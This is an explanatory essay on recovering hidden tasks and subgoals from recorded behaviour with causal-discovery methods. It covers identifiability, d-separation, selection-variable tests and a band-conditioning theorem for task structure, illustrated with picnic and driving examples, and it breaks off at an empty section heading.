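# Recovering hidden tasks from sequences of behaviour: what conditional independence can identify, and its limits

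## What it means to identify a hidden task

A record of behaviour usually shows what an agent did but not why. Task identification is the problem of inferring tasks, meaning the goals that the actions serve, from such records. Robotics researchers want to solve it so they can split long demonstrations into reusable skills. The same problem arises whenever someone has to judge from behaviour alone what a person or machine is trying to do. One approach is causal discovery, the branch of statistics that infers causes from patterns in data.

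One afternoon, a person shops for food, stops at the post office to send a parcel, drives to the park and has a picnic. This extends an example from *Identifying Selections for Unsupervised Subtask Discovery* (Qiu, Zheng and Zhang, 2024), in which going on a picnic means shopping first and then driving to the park. Any human onlooker would see at once that the parcel has nothing to do with the rest, because they already know about picnics. Another observer might lack this knowledge and have only a log of coded events, covering as many afternoons as they wanted. Some afternoons would have no parcel, some would have no picnic, and on some the person would shop and then go home. How much could this observer work out about the tasks?

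That depends on what counts as an answer. The observer might want to know only which steps belong together. The answer is then a table, the task structure, with a mark wherever a step serves a task:

| Step | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop for food | ✓ | |
| Post the parcel | | ✓ |
| Drive to the park | ✓ | |
| Have the picnic | ✓ | |

The table doesn't show that Task 1 is a picnic. In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove one theorem about this table and a separate one about which features of the situation a task depends on. For the picnic, these would include the contents of the shopping bag but not the colour of the car. Other researchers try to recover the agent's reward function, which gives numerical scores to states and actions. They assume that the agent maximises the long-run total of these scores. *A Lecture Note on Offline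 RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone determines the scores only up to an adjustment built from a function of the state.

People often confuse these targets, and identifying one may not help identify another. Someone who loves picnics and someone paid to test picnic baskets could fill in the same table but have very different rewards. The word "hidden" is also ambiguous. The task may be unmeasured, or it may be recorded, for example in a diary entry on whether the picnic happened, with only its links to the steps unknown. Zheng and colleagues' theorem about the table addresses the second, easier case, since it treats the task variables as observed.

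### Identifiability

Write M for a complete model of how the recordings come about: the tasks, the workings of the world, the agent's habits and all the probabilities. Let P(M) be the distribution of recordings that M produces, and Q(M) the quantity of interest, for instance the table above. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, start from a definition by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim. Q is identifiable under a set of assumptions if, for any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy them,

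P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂).

If two admissible models assign the same probability to every possible recording but fill in the table differently, more recordings cannot show which table is right. Identifiability therefore depends on which models the assumptions admit. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, makes this explicit by defining identification relative to a class of models. Adding models to the class can make a quantity unidentifiable, because a new model may match the data but give a different answer. A claim that the task structure is identifiable is incomplete unless it states the assumptions.

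Taken literally, the definition is also too strict for tasks, because swapping the headings "Task 1" and "Task 2" and moving the marks to match leaves the distribution of the recordings unchanged. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, discuss this "label swapping" for statistical models with hidden categories. With r categories there are r! equivalent labellings, and they regard recovery up to relabelling as enough for most practical work. A small change fixes the definition. Instead of requiring Q(M₁) = Q(M₂), it should require that Q(M₁) and Q(M₂) agree up to a stated ambiguity. For the table, this means that reordering the columns turns one version into the other, so two tables count as one answer when there are two unnamed tasks, and 120 do when there are five. The ambiguity has to be stated because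 a broad enough one would make any identifiability theorem trivially true.

A hidden task may be impossible to identify because the observations don't distinguish it from another. Suppose the log records only where the car is parked, and the supermarket and the post office share a car park. The log can't show which one the driver visited. *Task-Aware Identifiability* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as any function of the hidden state that an observer wants to recover, and shows that it is identifiable exactly when states with the same distribution of observations always have the same task value. If two equally likely states have the same distribution of observations but differ in the task, the best possible guess is wrong half the time, however many recordings of the same kind there are. A different kind of observation, such as footage from a camera inside the supermarket,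 might help.

Other failures are harder to spot because counting the unknowns does not reveal them. Allman and colleagues describe a model, due to Leo Goodman, in which a hidden category with three values lies behind four yes-or-no measurements. The model has 14 unknown numbers, fewer than the 15 free probabilities that the measurements supply, but the distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions. Infinitely many settings of the unknowns therefore fit the same data perfectly.

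All of this assumes that the observer knows P(M) exactly. Estimation from a finite number of afternoons is a separate problem. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the word "identifiability", insisted on this distinction in 1949. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, describe identification as the question of "what" we can learn from data and statistical inference as the question of "how". If the distribution doesn't determine a quantity, no method of estimation can converge on its value. But Maclaren and Nicholson point out that identifiability guarantees only a unique answer, not a stable one, so the answer may jump when the distribution changes very slightly. Since a distribution estimated from a finite sample is always slightly wrong, some quantities with exactly one correct value can't be estimated accurately from any realistic amount of data.

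### From trajectories to causal graphs

At each time step t, the world is in a state s_t, which might include where the person is and what is in the bag. The agent takes an action a_t, and the state and action influence the next state, s_{t+1}. The observer often sees only an observation o_t, such as a video frame, that depends on the state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions, and a policy is a rule that selects actions based on states. The task variable g stands for a task.

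A causal graph has a node for each of these variables and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a cycle. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows are its descendants. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, neither gives any further information about the other. The graph implies certain conditional independences, all of which follow from three small patterns.

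In a **chain**, X → Y → Z, X affects Z only through Y. For example, X could be whether a person shops, Y whether there is food in the car, and Z whether the person eats outdoors. Suppose the person shops on half of all days. There is food in the car on 80% of shopping days and 20% of other days, and the person eats outdoors on 90% of days with food in the car and 10% of days without. The chance of eating outdoors is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 on shopping days and 0.26 on other days, so X and Z are dependent. But among days with food in the car, the chance is 0.9 whether or not the person shopped, and among days without food it is 0.1 either way, so X and Z are independent given Y.

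In a **fork**, X ← Y → Z, the middle variable is a common cause. In this example, Y is sunshine, which occurs on half of all days. The person shops on 80% of sunny days and 20% of dull ones, and eats outdoors on 90% of sunny days and 10% of dull ones. Shopping does not influence where the person eats. Since 80% of shopping days are sunny, the chance of eating outdoors is again 0.74 on days with shopping and 0.26 on days without. Once the weather is known, knowing whether the person shopped does not help predict where they eat. Each of the eight possible combinations of X, Y and Z has the same probability as in the chain (0.36 for three times "yes"). If the middle column of the log were labelled only "Y", the observer could not tell whether the data came from the chain or the fork.

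In a **collider**, X → Y ← Z, by contrast, X and Z are independent but can become dependent when we condition on Y. Suppose the person tosses one coin to decide whether to shop (X) and another to decide whether to stop at the kiosk by the park (Z), and has a picnic (Y) if either stop supplies food. Over all days, the chance of a kiosk stop is one half whether or not the person shops. Among days with a picnic, it is still one half if the person shopped, but it is 1 if they did not, because the food must have come from the kiosk. Where the dependence appears varies with the rule for Y. If a picnic required both stops, X and Z could not vary among picnic days, so the dependence would appear only among days without a picnic.

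For larger graphs, researchers use a criterion called d-separation, which Pearl introduced. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) defines it for two variables and a set C of known variables. A path between the two variables is a series of links that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. The path is open if every collider on it is in C or has a descendant in C, and every other node on it is outside C. If no path is open, C d-separates the two variables. Descendants matter because they provide indirect evidence about the collider. For example, a photograph of the picnic is an effect of the picnic, so an observer who keeps only the afternoons with a photograph will also find the two coin tosses dependent.

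Two assumptions connect the graph to the data. Under the Markov condition, every variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Equivalently, every d-separation in the graph appears as a conditional independence in the distribution. Under faithfulness, the distribution has no other conditional independences, such as those that arise when two routes of influence cancel exactly. An observer who finds two steps dependent needs the Markov condition to conclude that some path between them is open, while one who finds them independent needs faithfulness to conclude that no path is open.

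### Why independences rarely settle the whole graph

Under both conditions, an observer with unlimited data has the full list of d-separations, but several graphs can share the same list. The chain, the fork and the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z all imply only that X and Z are independent given Y. Verma and Pearl (1990) showed in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders among those whose two causes are not linked. Graphs that match in this way form an equivalence class. Among graphs with the links X–Y–Z, the collider is alone in its class, which is why colliders are important in causal discovery.

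Which graph in a class is correct can matter in practice. Ni works through a chain X → Y → W in which each effect is a multiple of its cause plus bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise, with multipliers b and c. The chain, the fork and the reversed chain all fit the same distribution, but forcing X up by one unit raises the average of W by bc if the chain is correct and does nothing to W if either of the others is.

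The size of these classes depends on the kind of graph. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013) counts the classes for graphs with up to ten variables. The ratio of classes to graphs levels off near 0.267, which is fewer than four graphs per class on average, and classes with a single member are the most common. This average mostly reflects dense graphs, because it weights every graph equally and nearly all graphs are dense. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) proves that in random graphs where each variable has only a few links, the expected size of a class grows exponentially with the number of variables. The same is true when unmeasured common causes are allowed, and members of a class may then disagree even about which variables are linked. A graph of behaviour resembles these sparse graphs much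 more than dense ones, because most influence runs from one moment to the next.

Behaviour unfolds in a known order, though, and this removes much of the ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives a theorem of Pearl's for variables in a known time order. The distribution fixes the graph uniquely if only earlier variables can cause later ones, every combination of values has positive probability, there are no hidden variables, and the graph satisfies the Markov condition with no superfluous arrows. States and actions have time stamps, but a task variable has no agreed time stamp, since the picnic could be a plan that existed in the morning or something that the afternoon's actions brought about. If nobody has measured the task, the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes there are no hidden variables. The remaining ambiguity is therefore largely about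 the arrows between tasks and steps.

### What "nonparametric" removes and what it leaves

Assuming more about the form of the influences can shrink an equivalence class. In Ni's example, it is enough to keep the effects linear and assume that the noise is not Gaussian. When X causes Y, regressing Y on X leaves a residual that is independent of X, whereas regressing X on Y leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with Y but still depends on it. We can use this difference to identify the direction of the arrow. Gaussian noise also works if it has the same variance for every variable, but that assumption holds only in the right units. Converting one variable from minutes to hours makes it false without changing any cause.

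It is hard to see what evidence would support assumptions of this sort about how shopping influences driving. A nonparametric analysis avoids them. It assumes no functional form for the influences and no family of distributions for the noise, so its conclusions hold for any functions and noise that fit the graph. However, it also loses the asymmetries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when variables have discrete values and nothing is assumed about the functions, an observer can infer nothing beyond the equivalence class. Inferring more requires assumptions about the graph.

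Zheng and colleagues allow functions of almost any form, and tasks can stop, resume and interleave in any order. They describe this setting as completely nonparametric and free of structural constraints, but it does restrict the graph. States influence actions, and states and actions influence the next state unless the sequence breaks at that point. Actions influence tasks, and no arrow leaves a task. Each observation must also determine the underlying state, so that independences among states carry over to what the observer sees. The theorem about the table holds only where these assumptions are true of the world.

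Maclaren and Nicholson raise a further difficulty for nonparametric results in general. Identifiability may hold without any restriction on the functions involved, but they argue that stable estimation requires some restriction. An observer may therefore have to assume functional forms to apply a theorem that doesn't require them. In their simulated test of task structure, Zheng and colleagues generated linear Gaussian data and used a test based on correlations, which suits such data.

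The arrows between actions and tasks affect the table most directly of those that are still assumed. If they run from the task to the actions, they form a fork, and knowing the task removes the dependence it creates between two of its steps. If they run from the actions to the task, they form a collider, and knowing the task makes the two steps dependent.

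## Whether a goal is a cause or an effect of the actions

A person who buys bread and cheese may explain that they wanted a picnic. In this explanation, the goal is a cause of the shopping. The goal is also a cause in a goal-conditioned policy, which is a rule that chooses each action from the current state and a goal. Qiu and colleagues argue instead that a subgoal, meaning the goal of one part of a longer task, is an effect of the states and actions that achieve it. They offer three statistical tests to show that recorded behaviour has this structure.

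### Three places for a goal

Let d_t be the unknown variable at time t. Qiu and colleagues consider three positions for it between the state s_t and the action a_t:

- common cause: s_t ← d_t → a_t
- intermediate step: s_t → d_t → a_t
- common effect, or collider: s_t → d_t ← a_t

In all three graphs, the state and action influence the next state, and d_t influences d_{t+1}. No graph has an arrow directly from s_t to a_t, so any connection between the current state and action must come from d_t.

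When d_t is a common effect, it is called a selection variable and written g_t. The recording is assumed to contain only behaviour that reached some subgoal. Suppose drivers who approach a junction from the north must turn right to reach the park, and drivers from the south must turn left. Even if everyone turned at random, the direction of approach would perfectly predict the turn among drivers who reached the park, so someone who saw only those drivers would think they had chosen their turns deliberately.

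### The case for the collider

The argument for this graph rests on what would change if a person acted differently. In Qiu and colleagues' example, a person at home can go on a picnic or look up film showings, get tickets and see a film. The weather influences what the person does, but acting differently would not change the weather, so the weather is a common cause of the actions. Acting differently would change whether the person ends up at a picnic or in a cinema, so the arrow runs from the actions to the subgoal. The same holds at larger scales, where walking to the door contributes to reaching New York, which contributes to completing a business trip.

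This is right about achievements, but "subgoal" can also mean an intention. Forcing someone into a cinema doesn't make them want to see a film. Like the weather in the example, an intention affects the actions, but changing the actions doesn't change it. If the subgoal is an intention, the New York arrows reverse, because the business trip is the reason for walking to the door. The example therefore shows where an achieved subgoal belongs in the graph, but not that an achieved subgoal guides the actions.

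Zheng and colleagues make a related argument that if a task were a common cause of two steps, or lay between them in a causal chain, the steps would be independent given the task. They consider this unrealistic because it would turn the parts of a coherent plan into isolated events. But a common cause implies that independence only if nothing else connects the steps. For example, someone planning a picnic might find the supermarket closed and stop at a kiosk instead. Among people with the same intention, kiosk stops will be associated with failed shopping trips because the state, here an empty bag, connects the two. For this kind of coordination, the state must retain some information about earlier steps, but the task need not be a collider. The argument is therefore persuasive only if the two steps remain dependent given both the task and the states between them.

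### Three tests

Qiu and colleagues derive three conditions that a selection variable g_t should meet:

1. State–action test: s_t and a_t are dependent given g_t.
2. Next-action test: g_t and a_{t+1} are dependent given g_{t+1}.
3. Next-state test: s_{t+1} and g_t are independent given s_t and a_t.

Each follows from d-separation. Conditioning on d_t closes the path between state and action in the common-cause and intermediate-step graphs, but opens it in the collider graph. The next-action test uses the path g_t → g_{t+1} ← a_{t+1}, which conditioning on g_{t+1} opens because g_{t+1} is a collider. The next-state test can provide evidence against a common cause, because under that graph the path d_t → d_{t+1} → s_{t+1} stays open when s_t and a_t are known. Such a common cause would alter how the world responds to the same action in the same state, which a change of subtask should not do.

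| Graph | State–action test | Next-action test | Next-state test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | independent | independent | dependent |
| Intermediate step | independent | independent | independent |
| Collider | dependent | dependent | independent |

The state–action test alone separates the collider from the other two, and Qiu and colleagues prove that d_t is a selection variable if it passes this test. The proof assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness, and that d_t has the same single role at every step.

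The tests used two kinds of data. In the Driving data, a simulated car starts at the left end of a track and follows one of two paths to the right end. There are 100 trajectories, 50 for each path. The state is the car's position and orientation, and the action is its angular velocity. The Color data are artificial sequences of 300 steps and come in two versions, with 100 sequences each. In Color-3, each colour lasts for three steps. In Color-10, two ten-step patterns recur, one from red through yellow to blue and the other in the reverse order.

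The table below gives the average p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a dependence at least as strong as the one in the sample if the variables were independent, so a value near zero is evidence against independence.

| Test | Driving, step by step | Driving, steps pooled | Color-3 | Color-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State–action | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Next-action | 10⁻⁷ | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
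| Next-state | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

All four columns match the collider row. Under real independence, the p-values of a well-calibrated test average 0.5, and the Driving values for the next-state test are close to that. The Color average of 0.99 is too high for this, which results from how the Color data were made, as described below.

### From subgoals to reusable skills

The practical aim of this work is to cut demonstrations into pieces that a robot can reuse. Qiu and colleagues stack the states and actions of a trajectory into a matrix X, with one column per time step, and approximate it using a small set of template patterns. One array, O, holds J templates of up to L steps each. Another, H, marks with ones and zeros when each template starts. The approximation is

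X_{dt} ≈ Σ_j Σ_ℓ O_{djℓ} H_{j(t−ℓ)},

where d runs over the state and action measurements, j over the templates and ℓ over the steps within a template. Penalties push the entries of H towards zero or one, keep the ones rare and discourage templates that duplicate each other. The user supplies the number of templates and their maximum length.

On the simpler version of Color-3, the method found the boundaries between patterns almost perfectly. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false boundaries, was 0.99, against 0.91 and 0.82 for two earlier methods. A harder trial in a simulated kitchen used demonstrations of two tasks with four subtasks each, such as moving the kettle, turning on two burners and sliding open a cabinet. The robot then had to perform new combinations of subtasks it had already seen. On both new four-subtask tasks, the method earned higher returns, averaged over five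 training runs, than three other imitation-learning methods. It also outperformed them on a task with five subtasks.

These results are good evidence that the templates are useful, but they say little about whether goals are causes or effects of actions. The factorisation looks for repeated patterns, which would appear in either case. The kitchen robot's goals cause its actions by construction, because the program picks a subgoal and a goal-conditioned policy then computes an action from the state and that subgoal. Zheng and colleagues, who include two of the three people behind the earlier work, describe the factorisation as purely heuristic, since nobody has proved that it recovers the true task structure.

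### A goal that is a cause and passes every test

The three candidate graphs leave out the ordinary goal-conditioned policy, in which the agent looks at where it is and also has a goal. Its arrows are s_t → a_t ← g_t, with s_t and a_t influencing s_{t+1} as before and g_t influencing g_{t+1}. The goal is now a cause of the action, and d-separation gives the following:

- State–action test: the arrow s_t → a_t connects the two directly, and conditioning on g_t cannot close it. They are dependent.
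- Next-action test: the path g_t → a_t → s_{t+1} → a_{t+1} contains no collider and avoids g_{t+1}, so it stays open. They are dependent.
- Next-state test: any path that enters s_{t+1} from s_t or a_t is closed, because both are known and neither is a collider there. Any path that reaches s_{t+1} from a later variable must contain a collider in the future, with nothing known at or beyond it, so it is closed too. They are independent.

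This is exactly the collider row of the table.

The reader can confirm this with a numerical example. A driver on a two-lane road wants to reach either the park, whose turn-off is on the right, or the post office, which is straight on from either lane. Two fair coin flips decide the starting lane and the first goal, and the goal stays the same at the next step with probability 0.75. A driver who wants the park and is in the left lane changes lanes with probability 0.8. In every other situation, the driver changes lanes with probability 0.2. The car then ends up in a lane that suits the first goal with probability 0.9.

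Among drivers who want the park, the chance of a lane change is 0.8 in the left lane and 0.2 in the right, so state and action are dependent given the goal. The next-action test holds the next goal fixed, here at the park. Drivers whose current goal is also the park are in the left lane at the next step with probability 0.26, so they change lanes then with probability 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.356. If their current goal is the post office, both probabilities are 0.5. The current goal therefore predicts the next action even when the next goal is known. A driver who starts on the left and tries to change lanes ends up on the right with probability 0.9 whatever the goal, as the next-state test requires.

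The theorem still holds for the three graphs it covers. Qiu and colleagues leave out the arrow from state to action because, they argue, a policy is an inference from states to actions that the subgoal makes possible, not a direct causal relation. If they are right, the theorem doesn't apply to the driver above. But the tests can't justify leaving out the arrow, because they give the same results with or without it. Concluding from the tests that the subgoal is an effect depends on already assuming that the state does not influence the action except through d_t.

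The program that generated the Color data, for example, first picks a subgoal g_t, the colour to aim for, and then computes the action as a_t = s_t − g_t. The next state is s_t + a_t plus a little noise. (With these signs the state would move away from the subgoal, so the intended action is presumably g_t − s_t, but the argument is the same either way.) The subgoal is therefore a cause of the action, so the excluded arrow is present, yet the data pass all three tests. The formula also explains the p-value of 0.99. Since g_t = s_t − a_t, the state and action determine the subgoal exactly, so adding the subgoal cannot improve a prediction of the next state.

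Qiu and colleagues relax one assumption by letting common causes, intermediate steps and selections occur together. If state and action are still dependent given all the hidden variables, at least one of those variables must be a selection. This result requires conditioning on every intermediate step, but a direct arrow often stands for a step that nobody recorded, such as the driver's perception of the lane. Someone who recorded both the goal and this perception might find state and action independent, while someone who recorded only the goal would find them dependent and wrongly infer a selection.

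Zheng and colleagues restore the arrow from state to action. In their graph, one task is a common effect of actions at several steps, whereas the three tests are designed for a separate subgoal at each step. With a shared task, the state–action test finds dependence whichever way the arrows between task and actions point, because the arrow from state to action is enough to produce it. The next-state test distinguishes the two directions. If the task is an effect of both the current action and a later one, the next state influences the later action and, through it, the task. The next state and the task then remain dependent given the current state and action, so this graph fails the test, while the graph in which the task causes the same actions passes. In the 2026 theorem, the direction comes from the definition of a task as an effect, not from any such test.

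### Policies as inference from success

A defender of the collider can appeal to a well-developed mathematical framework called control as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds to each time step a variable O_t that equals 1 if the step is "optimal". Its probability depends on the reward r:

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)),

with rewards of zero or less so that the result is a probability. The state and the action are both causes of O_t, and there is no arrow from state to action. Before any conditioning, the agent picks actions uniformly at random. The policy comes from conditioning on success, as the distribution of a_t given s_t and O_t = 1 from that step onwards. Qiu and colleagues point out the parallel with their own graph, in which the subgoal takes the place of O_t.

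The driver in the lane example fits this description. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the driver changes lanes. The move that the original driver makes 80% of the time has a reward of 0, and the other move has a reward of −1.39, the logarithm of one quarter. A referee keeps each step with probability 1 if it contains the favoured move and with probability one quarter if it contains the other. The favoured move then makes up 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8 of the steps kept, the same share as for the original driver. The referee keeps five eighths of the steps whatever the lane and the goal, so the surviving record has the same distribution of lanes, goals and moves as the record of a driver who acts on a goal. If the assumptions admit both processes, then by the definition of identifiability no amount of such data can show which one produced the record.

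However, the second process is hard to believe as an account of how the data were produced. The Driving trajectories that Qiu and colleagues plot last about 110 steps. If the referee kept five eighths of the runs at every step, roughly one run in 3 × 10²² would survive to the end, and nobody collects demonstrations that way. The framework's users don't need the process to have happened. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the ability to learn from data that a different policy collected as the framework's main advantage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the inference involved as computation rather than statistical inference, and a computation can work back from success to actions even if the actions caused the success.

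The referee's version also has a mismatch in what g_t stands for. The common effect is the referee's approval, which equals 1 in every surviving record, but the goal that varies between the park and the post office is the standard the referee applies. If g_t is the approval, as in the parallel with O_t, it never varies in the data, so the next-action and next-state tests have no differing values of g_t to compare.

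Literal selection would also be detectable in behaviour wherever an action's outcome is uncertain. Suppose a safe road to the park earns a total reward of −3, while a shortcut earns 0 one time in ten and −10 otherwise. The shortcut's average reward is −9, so a sensible driver avoids it. But conditioning on success weights each option by the average of exp(reward), which is about 0.10 for the shortcut and 0.05 for the safe road. Two thirds of the selected trips take the shortcut, and in those trips it works more than 99.9% of the time. Levine explains that exact conditioning treats the agent as if it could partly control chance outcomes. The remedy is to hold the world's transition probabilities at their true values and adjust only the policy, which in this example cuts the shortcut's share to about 0.25%. The resulting policy only approximates the conditional distribution, so the claim that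 a policy simply is inference from success holds exactly only when the world is deterministic or, as in the lane example, when chance outcomes don't affect later success.

An observer who knows how often the shortcut really works could use this to check whether a recording was filtered for success. The next-state test can also reveal such filtering. Keeping only sequences that met their subgoals conditions on g_{t+1}, which opens the path g_t → g_{t+1} ← s_{t+1} and makes the next state depend on the current subgoal. The collider graph therefore passes the test only if the data weren't filtered by later subgoals. The Driving data show no sign of such filtering, but they wouldn't show any if the simulated car moves deterministically, because the state and action would then determine the next state.

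### What could settle the direction

An experiment could separate the two accounts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. Suppose roadworks move the park's turn-off to the left, and the driver knows it. A driver who acts on a goal will favour the left lane on the next trip. A driver who tosses coins will carry on as before, and only the set of trips that the referee keeps will change. Watching one driver over several trips, with none discarded, would therefore be enough to tell the two accounts apart.

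Passive recordings can also sometimes show whether the goal is a cause or an effect, at the first time step, before any earlier action has shaped the state. If the goal is a cause and is independent of the starting state, the first action is a collider, s_1 → a_1 ← g_1. The starting state and goal will then be independent across all runs but dependent among runs with the same first action. In Zheng and colleagues' graph, if the first action serves the task, the starting state influences the task through that action, so the two will be dependent across all runs. They may remain dependent among runs with the same first action, because the starting state can also influence the task through later states and actions.

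People often choose goals based on where they are. Someone passing the park may decide to stop there. State, goal and action are then all linked, so no independences hold among them, and every acyclic arrangement of the arrows belongs to the same equivalence class.

Recording intention and achievement separately resolves much of the dispute. A morning diary entry, "going on a picnic today", records an intention, which is a cause of the afternoon's actions, while an evening entry, "we had a picnic", records an achievement, which is an effect of them. The two entries will disagree when it rains or the car breaks down, so neither can replace the other. Zheng and colleagues' theorem about the task table applies to entries like the evening one.

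## Finding which steps share a task when the task is measured

Suppose the person scores each task in a diary every evening, with one score for how well the picnic went and another for how smoothly the parcel got sent. An observer with a log of many afternoons and the matching diary pages knows what the person did and how each task turned out, but neither record shows which steps contributed to which score. Zheng and colleagues prove that the joint distribution of the two records determines this, and their proof provides a test for working it out.

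### The graph and its segments

In equations, the graph introduced earlier takes this form over T time steps, with possible breaks between them:

a_t = π_t(s_t, η_t)

s_{t+1} = F_t(s_t, a_t, ξ_t) if steps t and t+1 are connected

s_{t+1} = F⁰_t(ξ_t) if they are not

Here η_t and ξ_t are independent noise terms, and the functions can differ from step to step. A video that cuts from a kitchen to a park on another day has a break at the cut. The observer doesn't need to know where the breaks are. A break could even follow every step, making all the states independent of each other.

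If step t is relevant to task g_i, the graph also contains s_t → a_t → g_i.

Zheng and colleagues divide the sequence into N segments of equal length L = T/N, where L is at least 2. They assume that all the steps in a segment serve the same tasks and that every task appears in at least two segments, so a task must occupy at least four time steps. The parcel errand doesn't qualify if the log records it as a single step, but it would if the log separately recorded wrapping and addressing the parcel at home, then queuing and paying at the post office.

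Zheng and colleagues suggest cutting any sequence into two-step segments, which don't have to match natural episodes and can be made without understanding what is going on in the sequence. This keeps errors small, but if a task starts or stops between the two steps of a segment, both steps still get the same label, so one of the labels is wrong.

### The test

To find out whether segments k and v both serve task g_i, where k comes before v, the observer compares the last state of each, s_{kL} and s_{vL}. The comparison holds fixed the states just before and after each of these, along with the task itself. Zheng and colleagues call this the band conditioning set:

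Z(k, v, i) = {s_{kL−1}, s_{kL+1}, s_{vL−1}, s_{vL+1}} ∪ {g_i}

Any state that would lie beyond the end of the sequence drops out. Their Theorem 1 assumes the Markov condition and faithfulness for the graph above. It reads:

**g_i is relevant to both segment k and segment v if and only if s_{kL} and s_{vL} are dependent given Z(k, v, i).**

With two-step segments, for example, the second segment is {3, 4} and the fourth is {7, 8}. These segments share the picnic task exactly when s_4 and s_8 are dependent given s_3, s_5, s_7, s_9 and the picnic score. This test can link steps that are hours apart, whereas the three tests that Qiu and colleagues proposed compare variables at the same or neighbouring steps. It conditions on at most five variables, however long the sequence is.

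The test doesn't use actions, so the observer doesn't have to record them. The observer doesn't need to see the states either, because the test can use the observations instead.

### Why the test works

The proof uses d-separation. It considers every path between s_{kL} and s_{vL} and asks which of them are open given the band set.

A path made up only of states and actions can leave s_{kL} either forwards or backwards in time. If it goes forwards to a later segment, it must pass through s_{kL+1}, which is known and isn't a collider on the path, so the path is closed. If it goes backwards, s_{kL−1} closes it for the same reason. So once the neighbouring states are known, any remaining dependence between the two segments must come through a task.

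A path through some other task g_j is also closed. Tasks have only incoming arrows, so g_j is a collider on the path, and it has no descendants and isn't in the band set. This argument assumes that the observer conditions on none of the other tasks. Someone who tested for the picnic using only afternoons when the parcel went off smoothly would open the paths through the parcel task, and could find dependence between two steps unrelated to the picnic.

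That leaves paths through g_i itself, which is a collider in the band set and therefore open. The path has to reach g_i through an action, and it has to get from s_{kL} to that action without being closed by a known state. Only two actions are within reach: a_{kL}, which the agent chose in that state, and a_{kL−1}, which helped to bring the state about. The same holds at the other end, which gives four forms:

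- s_{kL} → a_{kL} → g_i ← a_{vL} ← s_{vL}
- s_{kL} → a_{kL} → g_i ← a_{vL−1} → s_{vL}
- s_{kL} ← a_{kL−1} → g_i ← a_{vL} ← s_{vL}
- s_{kL} ← a_{kL−1} → g_i ← a_{vL−1} → s_{vL}

Because segments have at least two steps, a_{kL} and a_{kL−1} both belong to segment k, and a_{vL} and a_{vL−1} both belong to segment v. An open path therefore exists only if each segment contains an action that feeds into g_i. If either segment has no such action, the Markov condition makes the two states independent. If both segments serve the task, all of their actions feed into it, so the path in the first line exists. This holds even if every boundary is disconnected, because the path uses no arrow between time steps. Faithfulness then makes the two states dependent, which completes the proof.

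The published list of four open paths omits some. If steps kL and kL+1 are connected, the path s_{kL} → s_{kL+1} ← a_{kL} → g_i is also open, because s_{kL+1} is a collider whose value is known. The same can happen at the other end, so there can be nine open paths between the two states. The theorem still holds, because the extra paths also reach the task through a_{kL} or a_{vL}, which belong to the right segments.

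The forms also show why it helps to leave the actions out. No action is a collider on any of these paths, so an observer who recorded the actions and added them to the band set would close every path and find no shared tasks.

### A worked example

Consider four time steps in two segments, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The states are independent standard normal variables. Each action is the state plus noise of variance 1. The task is the sum of all four actions plus its own noise of variance 1. To apply the theorem, we compare s_2 and s_4 given s_1, s_3 and g, since there is no s_5.

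When the variables are Gaussian, a short calculation is enough to test conditional independence. *Estimating High-Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs with the PC-Algorithm* (Kalisch and Bühlmann, 2007) uses the fact that two Gaussian variables are conditionally independent exactly when their partial correlation is zero. The partial correlation is the correlation that remains after subtracting from each variable whatever the known variables predict linearly. The paper also gives a formula for adding known variables one at a time.

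Once s_1 and s_3 are known, s_2 and s_4 are still uncorrelated. The task still varies with s_2, s_4 and five noise terms, so its variance is 7, and its correlation with each of the two states is 1/√7. Bringing in the task gives

(0 − 1/√7 × 1/√7) / √((1 − 1/7)(1 − 1/7)) = −(1/7) / (6/7) = −1/6.

This isn't zero, so the two segments share the task. The minus sign matches the kiosk example, where shopping made a kiosk stop less likely among picnic days. DAGitty's *d-Separation Without Tears*, a tutorial adapted from Judea Pearl's book *Causality*, calls this pattern "explaining away".

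Suppose the task ignores the second segment, so that g = a_1 + a_2 plus noise. Then the state s_4 has no connection with g or anything else in the calculation, so the partial correlation is 0, as the theorem requires.

In this example, the states are already independent, so conditioning on the neighbouring states in the band set makes little difference. It matters more when each state depends on the previous step. If each new state is the average of the previous state and action, plus noise of variance 1, the correlation between s_2 and s_4 is 0.69 whether or not they share a task, so grouping steps by raw correlation would put them together. Given the band set, their partial correlation is −0.21 if the task depends on all four actions and exactly 0 if it doesn't depend on the second segment.

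### The edges of a segment

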